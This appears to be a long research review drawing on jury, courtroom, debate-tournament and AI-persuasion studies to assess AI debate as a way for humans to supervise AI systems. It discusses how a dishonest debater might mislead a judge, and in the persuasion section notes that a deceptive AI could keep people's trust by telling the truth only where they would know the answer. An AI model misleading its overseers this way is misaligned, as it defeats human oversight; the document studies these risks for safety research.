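We can't apply either figure to convictions in general, and neither includes guilty people whom juries acquitted. The figures also don't show how often the truth loses at trial. Suppose 50 of 1,000 defendants are innocent, and juries convict 40 of these and all 950 guilty defendants. About 4% of the convictions are wrong, but the innocent lose 80% of their trials. Now suppose 500 of the 1,000 are innocent, and juries convict 20 of them and 480 of the guilty. Again 4% of the convictions are wrong, but the innocent lose only 4%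 of their trials. To tell these situations apart, a researcher would need to know how many innocent people juries acquitted.

Appeals are not a reliable check either. *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* (Toglia, Helm and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 14% of the first 200 people exonerated by DNA in the United States had won any relief from an appeal court. The courts upheld the other convictions, often citing "overwhelming" evidence of guilt or errors too small to affect the verdict. American appeal courts work from the record of the original trial and mainly check whether the trial followed the rules. A second judge who reads the transcript of a misleading AI debate could be misled in the same way.

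### Two verdicts on the same case

Other studies asked the judge who presided over a jury trial what verdict he or she would have given. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel did this for 3,576 American criminal trials in the 1950s and published the results in *The American Jury* (1966). Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues repeated the comparison with about 300 trials from 2000 and 2001 and published the results in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005). The table leaves out trials where the jury could not agree on a verdict.

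| | 1950s | 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Both would convict | 65.6% | 64.1% |
| Both would acquit | 14.2% | 12.8% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 2.3% | 5.5% |

Judges and juries agreed in 80% of the earlier trials and 77% of the later ones. But both convict most defendants, so they would agree 62% of the time even if their verdicts on individual cases were unrelated.

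Much of the disagreement between judges and juries seems to be about how much proof is enough. When judges rated the evidence as medium strength, they would have convicted in 35 cases where the jury acquitted, and acquitted in only 10 where the jury convicted. Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that juries require stronger evidence than judges do to convict. They found little sign that complicated evidence or law led to more disagreement, which is mildly encouraging for debates on technical subjects. However, a judge and jury confused by the same evidence may still reach the same verdict.

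*Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) uses these agreement rates to estimate accuracy. If judge and jury are each right with probability p and their mistakes are independent, the probability that both are right or both are wrong is p² + (1 − p)². The agreement rate in the later trials was 0.77, which gives p ≈ 0.87.

Counting cases gives the same result. Judge and jury disagree in 23 of 100 trials, and one of them must be wrong each time. If each is wrong equally often, the jury is wrong in 11 or 12 of these. If their mistakes are also independent, both are wrong in about 2 of the other 77 trials, so the jury is wrong in about 13 altogether.

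Spencer argues that 87% is probably too high. Judges may be more accurate than juries, in which case more of the disagreements are the jury's mistakes. If judges are ten percentage points more accurate, the estimate for juries falls to 82%. Judge and jury also hear the same witnesses and lawyers, so false testimony can mislead both. If this happened in 10 of the 77 trials where they agreed, the jury would be right in only 78 or 79 trials out of 100. Comparing the verdicts of people who heard the same argument can't detect this systematic error, because the agreement rate would be the same.

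Spencer also fitted a model that treats each defendant's guilt as an unknown quantity and uses judges' and jurors' ratings of the evidence to help estimate it. One version of the model gives these results, rounded to whole defendants:

| Out of 100 defendants | Jury | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Convicts an innocent defendant (28 are innocent) | 7 | 10 |
| Acquits a guilty defendant (72 are guilty) | 10 | 1 |
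| Reaches the correct verdict | 83 | 88 |

By this estimate, the side defending the truth won 75% of jury trials when the defendant was innocent and 86% when the defendant was guilty. Convicting everyone would have been correct in 72 cases out of 100, but would have convicted all 28 innocent defendants. Juries were only 11 percentage points more accurate than that.

These numbers are very uncertain. The estimated share of innocent defendants whom juries convicted has a standard error of 7 points, and the gap in accuracy between judge and jury is no larger than its own standard error. The model also tends to class defendants as innocent when judge and jury both acquit because the evidence is weak, even though some of those defendants may be guilty. Spencer distinguishes a verdict that matches what really happened from one that correctly applies the law to the evidence. An acquittal for lack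 of proof can be legally correct even if the defendant is guilty. A supervisor using AI debate needs verdicts that match what really happened.

The cases that reach trial are also unusual. Plea bargains settle more than 90% of American criminal cases, and prosecutors tend not to take weak cases to court. The parties' expectations also affect which cases remain. If juries in one city are known for acquitting, prosecutors there may offer better deals in doubtful cases and take only strong ones to trial. Agreement between judge and jury ranged from 64% in Washington, DC to 89% in Maricopa County, Arizona, but Eisenberg and colleagues warn that different mixes of cases could explain such gaps. Two of their four sites were in the study because of concerns about hung juries.

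For AI debate, the close cases matter most. Spencer cites an analysis of part of Kalven and Zeisel's data. Judge and jury agreed in 614 of the 675 cases that the judge called clear (91%), but in only 307 of the 516 that the judge called close (59%). With these rates, Spencer's formula gives an accuracy of about 95% for clear cases and 72% for close ones. As with Boudreau and McCubbins's maths problems, accuracy can be good on average but much weaker on hard questions.

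### How much the lawyer matters

If truth has a strong advantage in court, replacing one competent lawyer with another should rarely change the outcome. This can be tested in some courts that assign lawyers to poor defendants by rotation or at random, so that different lawyers get similar cases. When clients choose their lawyers, comparing lawyers' records doesn't test this, because successful lawyers may attract clients with better cases.

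In Philadelphia, the court assigns every fifth murder defendant who can't afford a lawyer to a public defender's office. The other four get private lawyers whom a judge appoints and the county pays. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, used this rule to compare more than 3,000 defendants. They estimate that having a public defender cut the murder conviction rate by 19%, the chance of a life sentence by 62% and the expected time in prison by 24%.

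The raw results are less dramatic:

| Outcome | Initially assigned a private lawyer | Initially assigned a public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 54.3% |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 19.5% |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 9.8 years |
| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | 38.4% |

Many defendants changed lawyers after the initial assignment, which explains much of the difference between the raw results and the estimates. Only 59% of those assigned a public defender still had one at a later hearing, while 16% of those not assigned one had one by then. The initial assignment therefore changed the type of lawyer for only about 44 defendants in 100. Dividing each raw difference by 0.44 gives an estimate of the lawyer's effect.

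For life sentences, this turns a 7-point difference into a 15-point one, close to the published estimate. The result for time in prison also matches. But the difference in murder convictions becomes only 5 points, or about 9%, half the published figure. The rest presumably comes from adjusting for other differences between the defendants. Since the raw difference in murder convictions could easily be due to chance, the finding about convictions is less secure than the ones about sentences.

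Even so, the lawyers clearly affected the sentences. We would expect about the same share of defendants in each group to deserve life sentences. If there is one right sentence for each defendant, the 7-point gap means the two groups' error rates add up to at least 7 points. The data don't show which group got the wrong sentence more often.

Eloquence may have contributed little to the public defenders' advantage. They worked in pairs, with investigators, and had their own budget for expert witnesses, whereas a private lawyer had to ask a judge to approve the expense. Anderson and Heaton's interviewees said the system made private lawyers less likely to prepare cases as well. The public defenders' clients also pleaded guilty more often, so part of the advantage probably came from negotiating or from advising clients when to accept an offer.

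Lawyers in the same office also get different results. In *The Luck of the Draw*, Abrams and Yoon (2007) studied 76 public defenders in Las Vegas, whose office assigned 11,866 felony cases among them at random. Clients of a lawyer at the 90th percentile for results went to prison or jail 14 percentage points less often than clients of one at the 10th. Clients of a lawyer with ten years' experience spent 17% less time behind bars, on average, than clients of a first-year lawyer.

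*Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System* (Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh, 2026) found a smaller effect for less serious charges in a Texas county. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of lawyer effectiveness raised the chance that a court would dismiss the case by 6 percentage points. Contrary to the Las Vegas result, the better lawyers had less experience, and they were less likely to have attended a top law school, so a CV is evidently a poor guide to how effective an advocate is.

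None of these studies shows whether lawyers' skill helps or hurts the truth. To find out, a researcher would have to measure lawyers' effects on innocent and guilty clients separately. Much of the lawyers' influence also seems to come before trial, in dealings with prosecutors who know the evidence well, so it is weak evidence about how easily a skilled speaker can mislead a judge.

However, Mikdash and colleagues also report that part of their results came from cases with more legal ambiguity. We would expect this if the advocate matters less when the answer is clear.

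### Opposing experts

Expert testimony is the part of a trial most similar to AI debate. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court made judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of court. It also pointed to safeguards against bad science that judges admit, including cross-examination and testimony from an opposing expert.

The psychologist Margaret Kovera and colleagues have tested these assumptions for years. Her laboratory's summary, *Expert Evidence*, describes a survey in which judges were as likely to admit flawed research as valid research. Lawyers had similar trouble recognising flaws. Jurors without help failed to notice confounds (other differences between a study's groups that could explain its result) or signs that the researchers had influenced the outcome.

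Opposing experts find the flaws in a bad study when researchers ask them to testify against it. Levett and Kovera (2008), in *The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors*, tested whether this kind of testimony helps jurors. Mock jurors read a criminal trial transcript in which the defence's expert relied on either sound or flawed research. In some versions, no expert replied. In others, a prosecution expert either gave standard testimony or specifically addressed the defence expert's methods.

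The opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of all expert testimony, but no better at telling the flawed research from the sound. Jurors convicted more often when an opposing expert testified, regardless of whether this expert discussed the other expert's methods or whether those methods were sound.

Scepticism is a poor substitute for noticing the flaw. Suppose jurors hear about 50 sound studies and 50 flawed ones, and believe 70% of each. They judge 50 of the 100 studies correctly. If a rebuttal helps them see the flaws, they might still believe 70% of the sound studies but only 40% of the flawed ones, and so judge 65 correctly. If it makes them doubt everything, they might believe 50% of each, and would still judge only 50 correctly.

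This is a serious problem for AI debate because an expert can find an error and explain it, and the judge may still be no more likely to reject the bad argument than a good one. Kovera's laboratory attributes the result to jurors assuming that experts say what their side pays them to say, and that disagreement between experts means scientists have not settled the question. A debate judge has even more reason to make the first assumption, since one of two debaters with assigned answers is always arguing for a falsehood. The second assumption could mislead the judge about any settled question, because debate gives each answer one advocate no matter how strong the evidence for it is.

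Doubt about both experts hurt the defence in Levett and Kovera's trial because it made the defence's own expert less useful. The harm may be different in AI debate. A judge who distrusts both sides equally has to fall back on a prior belief or a guess, and may do only as well as someone who heard no debate.

The experiment was a limited test of rebuttal, since jurors read a fixed transcript and could not ask about anything they didn't understand. Some courts in Australia and Canada use a procedure meant to make expert disagreement easier to follow. Before the trial, the two sides' experts write a joint report listing where they agree and disagree. They then testify together about only the disagreements and question each other in front of the court. An AI debate could use a similar report to direct the judge's attention to the disputed step, but a debater rewarded only for winning would have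 little reason to concede a point that hurts its case.

### Cross-examination

The Supreme Court also relied on cross-examination, in which a lawyer questions the other side's witness, as a safeguard. In a simulated lawsuit about a hostile workplace, it did not seem to make jurors more sensitive to flaws in an expert's research (Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert, 1999).

Austin and Kovera (2015) later obtained a more favourable result when the research being challenged lacked a control group, a comparison group that did not receive the treatment. A missing control group may be easier to explain than a confound. If a firm says that 80% of people with colds recovered within two weeks of taking its pill, a lawyer only has to ask how many would have recovered without it. This fits the evidence on demonstrable answers, where people often accepted a short explanation once they heard it.

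The lawyer still has to know which question to ask, and many lawyers don't recognise flawed research. An AI debater with the same knowledge as its opponent should be better at knowing what to ask, but the judge may not understand the answer.

### Adversarial procedure and prior bias

John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and their co-workers ran the best-known experiments supporting the adversarial system, published together in 1975. They compared procedures ranging from adversarial ones, where the parties present the evidence, to inquisitorial ones, where an official investigates. According to Crombag's *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (2003), they concluded that adversarial procedure is better at establishing the facts and at counteracting bias. The participants also preferred it, whichever system their own country used.

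The claim about bias matters for AI debate because a judge with a strong prior belief may stop looking for evidence too early, or look only for evidence that supports the belief. An advocate for the other side ensures that the judge hears the case against that belief. This should help most when the judge would otherwise have overlooked something, and less when the judge hears the opposing case and rejects it.

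There are good reasons not to generalise from these results. People's preference for a procedure is evidence that it feels fair, not that it finds the truth. Block and colleagues' experiments showed that the comparison also depends on who has which information. Real inquisitorial systems also vary. In the Netherlands, for example, judges rely heavily on a file compiled during the prosecutor's investigation and rarely question witnesses in court. An experiment with one kind of investigator may be weak evidence about a system that works differently.

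Toglia and colleagues compared known wrongful convictions in the United States and in England and Wales, which have adversarial systems, with those in the Netherlands, which has an inquisitorial one. They found false confessions, mistaken eyewitnesses and official misconduct under both systems. But known cases don't show which system makes more mistakes, because a country that looks harder for mistakes will find more of them.

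Trials can differ from AI debate in what the two sides know. A defence lawyer may not know whether the client is guilty, and may have no way to show that a sincere eyewitness is wrong. Some wrongful convictions therefore happen because nobody in the courtroom could demonstrate the truth, and these provide little evidence about a debate between two systems that both know the answer.

### Which features of a trial carry over

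AI debate has the basic structure of a trial, but not all the rules that surround it.

| Feature | In a criminal trial | In an AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for lying | A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution for perjury | A debater loses reward only if the judge sees through the lie or a later check exposes it |
| Rules of evidence | A judge can exclude irrelevant, unfairly prejudicial or unlawfully obtained evidence | The software can verify quotations, but usually nobody removes misleading arguments |
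| Burden of proof | The prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt | Most experiments treat the two answers equally, though a supervisor could favour one |
| Resources | One side often has more money, time or investigators | Two copies of the same system have the same abilities, but one answer may be harder to defend |
| Knowledge of the truth | Lawyers on both sides may be unsure what happened | Both debaters are supposed to know more than the judge, but may be unable to find a hidden error |

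A supervisor could copy some of the missing rules. Penalties for lying would require checks that don't depend on the judge. Rules of evidence would require a referee who can tell when an argument is misleading, which may be as hard as judging the debate.

The burden of proof is easier to copy, but it mostly reduces one kind of mistake by increasing another. In Spencer's estimates, juries convicted 3 fewer innocent people per 100 defendants than judges would have, and acquitted 9 more guilty ones. A supervisor deciding whether software is safe to run might accept a similar tradeoff and require the side arguing for safety to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. The supervisor would then approve dangerous software less often but reject safe software more often.

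## Competitive and public debates: merit against skill

The studies of randomly assigned lawyers could isolate the effect of the advocate, but courts don't randomly assign lawyers to the prosecution or the defence. Debating tournaments do assign speakers to sides randomly, and dozens of rooms debate the same motion at once. The motions, such as "This House regrets the EU's introduction of freedom of movement", have no known answers. If one side wins in most rooms, the cause must be the motion, the format or the judges' opinions, because neither side has better speakers on average. If some people keep winning whichever side they are given, the cause is their skill, or something else about them that judges like.

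The big international university tournaments use a format called British Parliamentary. Each debate has four teams of two. Two teams, called the government, argue for the motion, and the other two, called the opposition, argue against it. All four teams have 15 minutes to prepare and may not look anything up. An opening team from each side speaks first, then a closing team from each side, and the opposition gives the last speech. Judges rank the four teams, which receive three, two, one and no points, so a team's points equal the number of teams it beat.

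### How much the side matters

WUDC 2023's *Motion Statistics*, the published results of that year's world championship, cover nine preliminary motions with 64 debates on each. If neither side nor speaking order mattered, every position would average 1.5 points. The actual averages were:

| | Opening team | Closing team |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 1.48 | 1.32 |
| Opposition | 1.75 | 1.45 |

These figures mean that the opposition team ranked higher in about 55% of direct comparisons between a government team and an opposition team. Speaking late did not help. The closing opposition speaks last but scored slightly below average, and opening teams did better than closing teams on eight of the nine motions, perhaps because they could use the best arguments first. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the last speaker has an advantage on some questions, but judges who hear eight speeches and then discuss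 them don't seem to be overly swayed by the last one.

The side mattered much more on some motions than on others. Opposition teams ranked higher in 71% of the comparisons on the motion that Taiwan should pursue friendlier ties with China, but in only 44% on whether people should see the quality of art as subjective. By a rough calculation, four of the nine motions had a gap too large to attribute to chance, and all four favoured the opposition. Smaller tournaments sometimes produce more extreme results. Parlance 2025's *Motion Statistics* show the opposition winning all ten debates on whether India should invest in local sports over global ones. If the sides were evenly matched, one side or the other would win all ten about once in 500 times.

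These imbalances remain after organisers have tried to remove them by looking for motions with reasonable arguments on both sides. They would reject a motion that 15 is a prime number, for example. Tournaments therefore probably make skill look more important, relative to the merits of a case, than it would be on a question with a clear answer. But an advantage for one side doesn't show that it is right, because its arguments may just be easier to think of in 15 minutes.

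Assigning sides by lot would be more informative on questions with known answers, because an experimenter could then compare the advantage of truth with the advantage of skill. Suppose the honest side wins 60 of 100 debates between equally good debaters (odds of 3 to 2), and one debater is good enough to win 75 of 100 debates against ordinary opponents when neither side has the better case (odds of 3 to 1). If this debater has to defend the false answer, and the two advantages combine as they do in chess ratings, the odds of the lie winning are 3 divided by 1.5, or 2 to 1, which is about 67 debates in 100. If the honest side instead won 90 of 100 debates between equals, the same liar would win only 25. An experimenter could therefore infer little about safety from the honest side's win rate without also knowing how much better than its opponent a dishonest debater could become.

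### What judges respond to

Under tournament rules, judges should act as informed citizens with general knowledge, and weigh what the teams said instead of their own knowledge or beliefs. A judge in an AI debate has a similar task, but may also use their own knowledge if it is correct.

An early study suggests that judges can set their opinions aside. Scott (1954), in *The Objectivity of Debate Judges*, asked 44 American debate coaches for their views on a motion before they judged debates on it at a tournament in 1951. Their opinions had no significant effect on their 158 decisions or on the marks they gave. But with so few decisions, a bias of ten percentage points could easily have been missed. The coaches were also professionals who knew that other coaches would complain about a partisan verdict.

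It is harder to find out how often debate judges agree. *Inter-Judge Agreement*, an analysis of two American speech contests held in 1990, noted how little research there was on the subject for such events. Tournament rules also hide much of the disagreement. Nguyễn (2021), in *Words Matter?*, explains that judges at the European and world championships first rank the teams separately, then discuss their rankings and try to reach a unanimous decision, voting only if time runs out. The archives keep only the final ranking, so they don't show whether three judges agreed from the start or two of them gave way. A supervisor who lets a panel of debate judges confer should record each judge's verdict beforehand, since the split is useful evidence of how close the question was.

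In the *Monash Debating Review* (2013), Emma Pierson analysed 35,062 speaker scores from 14 debating championships. Each additional year of experience was associated with about 1.8 more points per speech, on a scale that in practice runs from 50 to 100. Men scored 1.2 points more than women on average, and their greater experience explained only part of the gap.

Pierson could not show that any individual judge was biased. But among 17 judges who worked at both the European and the world championships in 2013, those who favoured one sex at one championship tended to favour the same sex at the other. This suggests that judges have stable preferences of some kind, though the sample is small.

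Nguyễn examined 39,168 scores from later championships and found a much smaller gap, of about 0.06 standard deviations. It disappeared when she compared men and women in the same debate. Equal scores within a debate can't rule out bias, however, because organisers match teams with similar records after the first round. If judges underrate women, a good female speaker will end up in a weaker room, where the same underrating brings her score down to the level of her opponents'. Nguyễn's separate analysis of recorded speeches gives somewhat better evidence. After accounting for how people spoke, she found no robust sign that judges applied different standards to men and women, except in how they treated filler words such as "um".

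Language made a bigger difference. In the recorded speeches, non-native English speakers scored 0.92 standard deviations lower than native speakers, and 0.46 lower after adjustment for factors such as university ranking and topic. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.46 means that a native speaker would outscore a comparable non-native speaker about 63% of the time. Some of the gap may come from prejudice against accents, and some from less fluent speakers getting through fewer arguments in seven minutes. Either way, a speaker's ease with the language affects the result, even though sides are drawn by lot and non-native speakers get the better side as often as anyone else. Two copies of an AI system would be equally fluent, but in experiments with human debaters, fluency could decide a debate that the experimenter takes as evidence about truth, unless the same people argue both honest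 and dishonest sides.

### Coming to believe the side one drew

Honest debaters may have an advantage partly because people may argue badly for things they don't believe. Someone defending a false answer might hesitate, leave out the strongest points or sound half-hearted. Tournaments are a good place to test this because they assign sides at random, so people regularly have to argue against their own opinions.

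*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. After preparing their speeches but before debating, they estimated the probability that factual statements related to the motion were true. For the freedom of movement motion, one statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the EU's border-free area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. The debaters also estimated how likely their side was to do well in the other rooms. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning a cash prize.

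Fifteen minutes of preparation was enough to shift debaters' beliefs. Those arguing for the motion rated facts that helped their side as about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that the case for the motion would win in other rooms. Other people were speaking there, so this was confidence in the case, not in their own ability.

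The debate did not bring the two sides together. Afterwards, debaters could list more arguments for the opposing side (3.5 on average, up from 2.8), but the gap in factual beliefs only fell from 7 points to 5, which could be due to chance. About 80% of the remaining gap was still there the next day. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. When asked to predict the effect, the tournament judges expected it and even overestimated the shift in factual beliefs, so the debating community evidently has this bias despite knowing about it.

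A 7-point gap between the sides means that each moved only 3 or 4 points, so most people who drew a side they disagreed with presumably still disagreed with it when they stood up to speak. For AI debate, it matters more whether this disagreement hurt their performance. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters scored slightly higher when their original beliefs matched the side they drew, but the difference could have been due to chance.

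Some evidence suggests that conviction helps. In a laboratory experiment described in Imperfect Cognitions' *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), people became more confident about their own test results when they learned that they could earn money by convincing others. That confidence made them more persuasive, both in what they said and in how they said it. A dishonest debater who comes to believe the assigned answer may therefore no longer have the disadvantage of arguing without conviction. An honest debater probably gains confidence in the same way, so self-persuasion would shrink the honest side's advantage without reversing it.

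These results may not apply to questions with provable answers. Nobody can prove that a tournament motion is false, so a debater can always find some sincere reason to support it. Someone who has just read the proof that the bat-and-ball answer is 5 cents can't talk themselves into 10 cents so easily. Experienced debaters also shifted their factual beliefs only about half as much as less experienced ones, which suggests that good debaters can argue a case without coming to believe it. Experimenters should therefore not rely on disbelief to weaken the dishonest side, particularly if the debaters have practised. The evidence on AI debaters is mixed, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) also reports that an AI judge rated arguments against the debaters' beliefs as clearer and better supported.

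The findings also suggest that debaters would give biased replies if asked afterwards which answer they really think is right. Even once the result no longer mattered to them, they would lean towards the side they had been given, which limits the use of such questions as a check on the debate.

### Audiences that vote twice

Most audiences have no training in judging. Intelligence Squared is a series of public debates in which two teams of experts argue before a live audience. The audience votes before and after the debate, and the team whose share of the vote grows more wins. In a debate on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", the side in favour won because its share rose by 20 percentage points, while the share against rose by 5.

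Scoring by change is meant to stop a team from winning just because the audience already agreed with it, but it can give a misleading idea of what the audience thinks. Suppose 10% of the audience support a motion at first, 70% oppose it and 20% are undecided. If the final figures are 30%, 65% and 5%, the supporters win by a wide margin even though almost two-thirds of the audience still oppose the motion. A supervisor using AI debate has to act on the judge's final opinion, so a debater who moves a judge with a strong prior belief halfway to the truth may still have failed.

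In *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016) studied 108 of these debates. They identified each team's main points from the words it used much more than its opponents did in the opening statements. They then measured how much time each team gave to its own points and to its opponents' during the half-hour discussion that followed. They also tracked new points, meaning words that one team introduced in the discussion and the other then used at least twice.

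Winning teams took up more of the new points that their opponents raised. Annotators checked a sample of these responses and found that the team was challenging its opponents' point in 26 of the 37 usable cases. In the Millennials debate, for instance, one side said that young people had an advantage as "digital natives", and the other replied that an older generation had founded the companies that made them digital natives. Winners also tended to cut back more sharply on their prepared points once the discussion began.

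A statistical model using these patterns could pick the winner 63% of the time, or 65% when it used only the most helpful measures. Guessing would give about 50%, since each side won about half the debates. Counting applause and laughter gave 60%, but there were too few debates to tell whether the difference from 65% was real. Neither the number of words each side spoke nor a simple count of which words they used helped predict the winner.

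This is mildly encouraging for AI debate, because a team that ignored its opponents and repeated a prepared message tended to lose. However, the cause is unclear. Replying may win votes, or a team with the better case may find it easier to reply. The experts were also not randomly assigned to sides, so the team that replied well may have had better speakers.

Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017), in *Winning on the Merits*, tried to separate the strength of the arguments from the style of the speakers in 118 debates. Features of language alone predicted 66% of the winners. When their model also accounted for the topics the teams discussed, and allowed some topics to be more persuasive than others, it predicted 74%. They conclude that winning sides use stronger arguments.

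The extra eight points amount to about nine debates. The model also had no independent measure of argument quality. It estimated the strength of arguments from the debates and their results, so an argument that impressed audiences because it was vivid or flattering would count as strong, whether or not it was sound. The result is evidence that content, and not only style, affects votes, but it leaves open whether audiences prefer the more accurate content.

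According to *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?* (2024), earlier research has shown that people's prior beliefs also influence how they interpret arguments and how persuasive they find them. Several researchers, including Durmus and Cardie, who studied debates on the website Debate.org, have used such beliefs to predict which arguments will persuade people. Scott's coaches seemed to resist this influence, but they had experience and a professional duty to be fair. Ordinary readers voting online have neither, which is a reason to train debate judges instead of recruiting whoever is available.

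### A $100,000 debate about a fact

Tournament speakers have 15 minutes to prepare, and public debates last an evening. A debate about the origin of COVID-19 had far more time and money behind it. Rootclaim, a group founded by Saar Wilf, publishes probabilities for disputed questions. It put the probability that the virus came from a laboratory at 89%, according to the blog post *High Stakes Bet on CoViD's Origins*. Wilf had offered to bet $100,000 on Rootclaim's conclusions and to debate anyone who accepted. The challenger was Peter Miller, a commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten who was not a public figure, according to that blog's *Practically-A-Book Review*. Miller argued for zoonosis, the theory that the virus passed to people from animals.

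The format met several of the conditions that sceptics of debate ask for. Both sides had to agree on the judges. The three rounds covered different parts of the evidence, with opening statements of about 90 minutes and a further session for the judges' questions. The sides exchanged slides ten days before each round and sent written replies to the judges and each other two days before. Rootclaim could also bring in Yuri Deigin to speak in the round on genetics. The judges could ask about anything they had not understood, unlike the judge in the basic form of AI debate, who stays silent.

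The judges decided in favour of zoonosis, but Wilf did not accept that this settled the question. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (2024), he argues that Rootclaim lost because it was too fair. It had tried to put the opposing theory in its best light, so it never claimed that any piece of evidence was extremely unlikely if the virus came from animals. He says that Miller did give extreme numbers, and that when the judges could not tell who was right, they ended up somewhere between the two sides, which favoured the side with the more extreme figures.

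In an invented example, one piece of evidence really favours a laboratory origin by 10 to 1 and another favours an animal origin by 10 to 1, so together they cancel out. Each side says the evidence against it is worthless, or 1 to 1. Rootclaim reports its own evidence accurately, at 10 to 1, while its opponent claims 1,000 to 1. A judge who takes the geometric mean of the two sides' figures puts the first piece at about 3 to 1 and the second at about 32 to 1. The judge then concludes that an animal origin is ten times as likely as a laboratory one, although the evidence is evenly balanced.

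Froeb and colleagues found the same incentive to exaggerate in their model of trials. A supervisor who asks AI debaters for probabilities should expect it too. But this explanation holds only if the judges did split the difference. A side may also give larger numbers because its evidence is stronger, and in that case the judges were right to be moved by them. The extreme figures also didn't clearly help Miller with the wider public. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* reports that many readers held the calculations against him, and that he had meant them as a joke.

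There is no known answer to check the verdict against, so people can keep disagreeing about what the debate showed. Someone who already favoured zoonosis can say that a long and careful debate reached the truth, while someone who favoured a laboratory origin can say that the better debater won. A single contest can't decide between these explanations, because Miller and Wilf each argued only one side. The tournament method would help. If twenty pairs of well-prepared debaters drew sides by lot and argued the same question before separate judges, a large majority for one side would be hard to attribute to individual talent, though it could still reflect a mistake that all the judges shared.

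## Open argument: does falsehood persuade as well as truth?

Researchers can separate the strength of a case from the skill of the speaker by having the same persuader argue for both true and false claims, then comparing how much the audience's views change. They have recently run this test with AI systems as the persuaders and members of the public as the audience. Most of these experiments have no opposing speaker, so they measure the advantage that truth has before anyone replies.

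### One adviser, right and wrong answers

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 people an online quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some people worked alone. The others chatted about each question with a persuader who was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Some persuaders were people, who earned money for succeeding, and the rest were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024. The quiz takers earned money for correct answers. They knew their chat partner might be a person or an AI, and might not be helpful.

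A follow-up experiment used another AI model, DeepSeek v3, and a partly different set of questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and the last column averages the two before it.

| Persuader | Working alone | Persuader argues for the right answer | Persuader argues for the wrong answer | Average with a persuader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid humans | 70.2 | 78.0 | 62.4 | 70.2 |
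| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2 | 82.4 | 55.1 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3 | 83.6 | 57.8 | 70.7 |

From the quiz taker's perspective, this is consultancy with very short speeches. On average, advice from a human who lied half the time did not change the quiz taker's accuracy, and advice from an AI that did the same slightly lowered it. Claude was more persuasive than the humans both when telling the truth and when lying, but its advantage was larger when lying.

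Most people still resisted the lies, but many of them presumably knew the answer already, so this may not show an advantage for truth. Suppose that people working alone know the answer to 40 questions in 100 and guess the other 60, getting half of the guesses right. That gives the 70% in the table. An honest Claude then corrects about 12 of the 30 wrong guesses. If a lying Claude can't persuade people who know the answer, it changes about 15 of the 30 right guesses to wrong ones. On this simple model, truth has no advantage among people who don't know the answer, and AI debate is meant for judges in that position.

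The quiz takers became harder to deceive as they went on. Claude's success rate when arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success rate with right answers did not fall significantly. People also followed Claude less after a question on which they had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer despite its arguments. They apparently used the questions they could answer to decide how much to trust it on the others. A deceptive system could try to keep their trust by telling the truth whenever they were likely to know it.

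Liu and colleagues looked for features of the chats that might explain Claude's advantage over the human persuaders. The best candidate was Claude's use of words that express complete certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", which a liar can use as easily as anyone else.

### Out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Quiz takers have little reason to care which answer is right, apart from the money. Conspiracy theories are a harder test because people can be attached to them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group chatted with the model about something else.

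Participants rated their belief from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The conversation lowered it by 16.8 points more than the control conversation in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. That is about a fifth of the original belief. Costello, Pennycook and Rand contacted the first group again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the conversation ended. The effect was smaller, at about 6 points, among people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world.

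In 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the study, warned readers about problems with the study's data. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that Costello, Pennycook and Rand had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The three released corrected data in September 2026 and still report a fall of about 20% that lasts two months, now based on 2,044 people. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

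Related experiments have extended this finding to other beliefs. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, found that AI conversations reduced belief in election fraud among 1,802 Republicans who had endorsed such claims, most of all among the firmest believers. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that the method also works on theories that are still emerging. The finding looks sound, and it counts against the view that people with a strong prior belief ignore evidence. But the AI argued for the truth in all these experiments, so they can't show whether it would have been as persuasive arguing for a falsehood.

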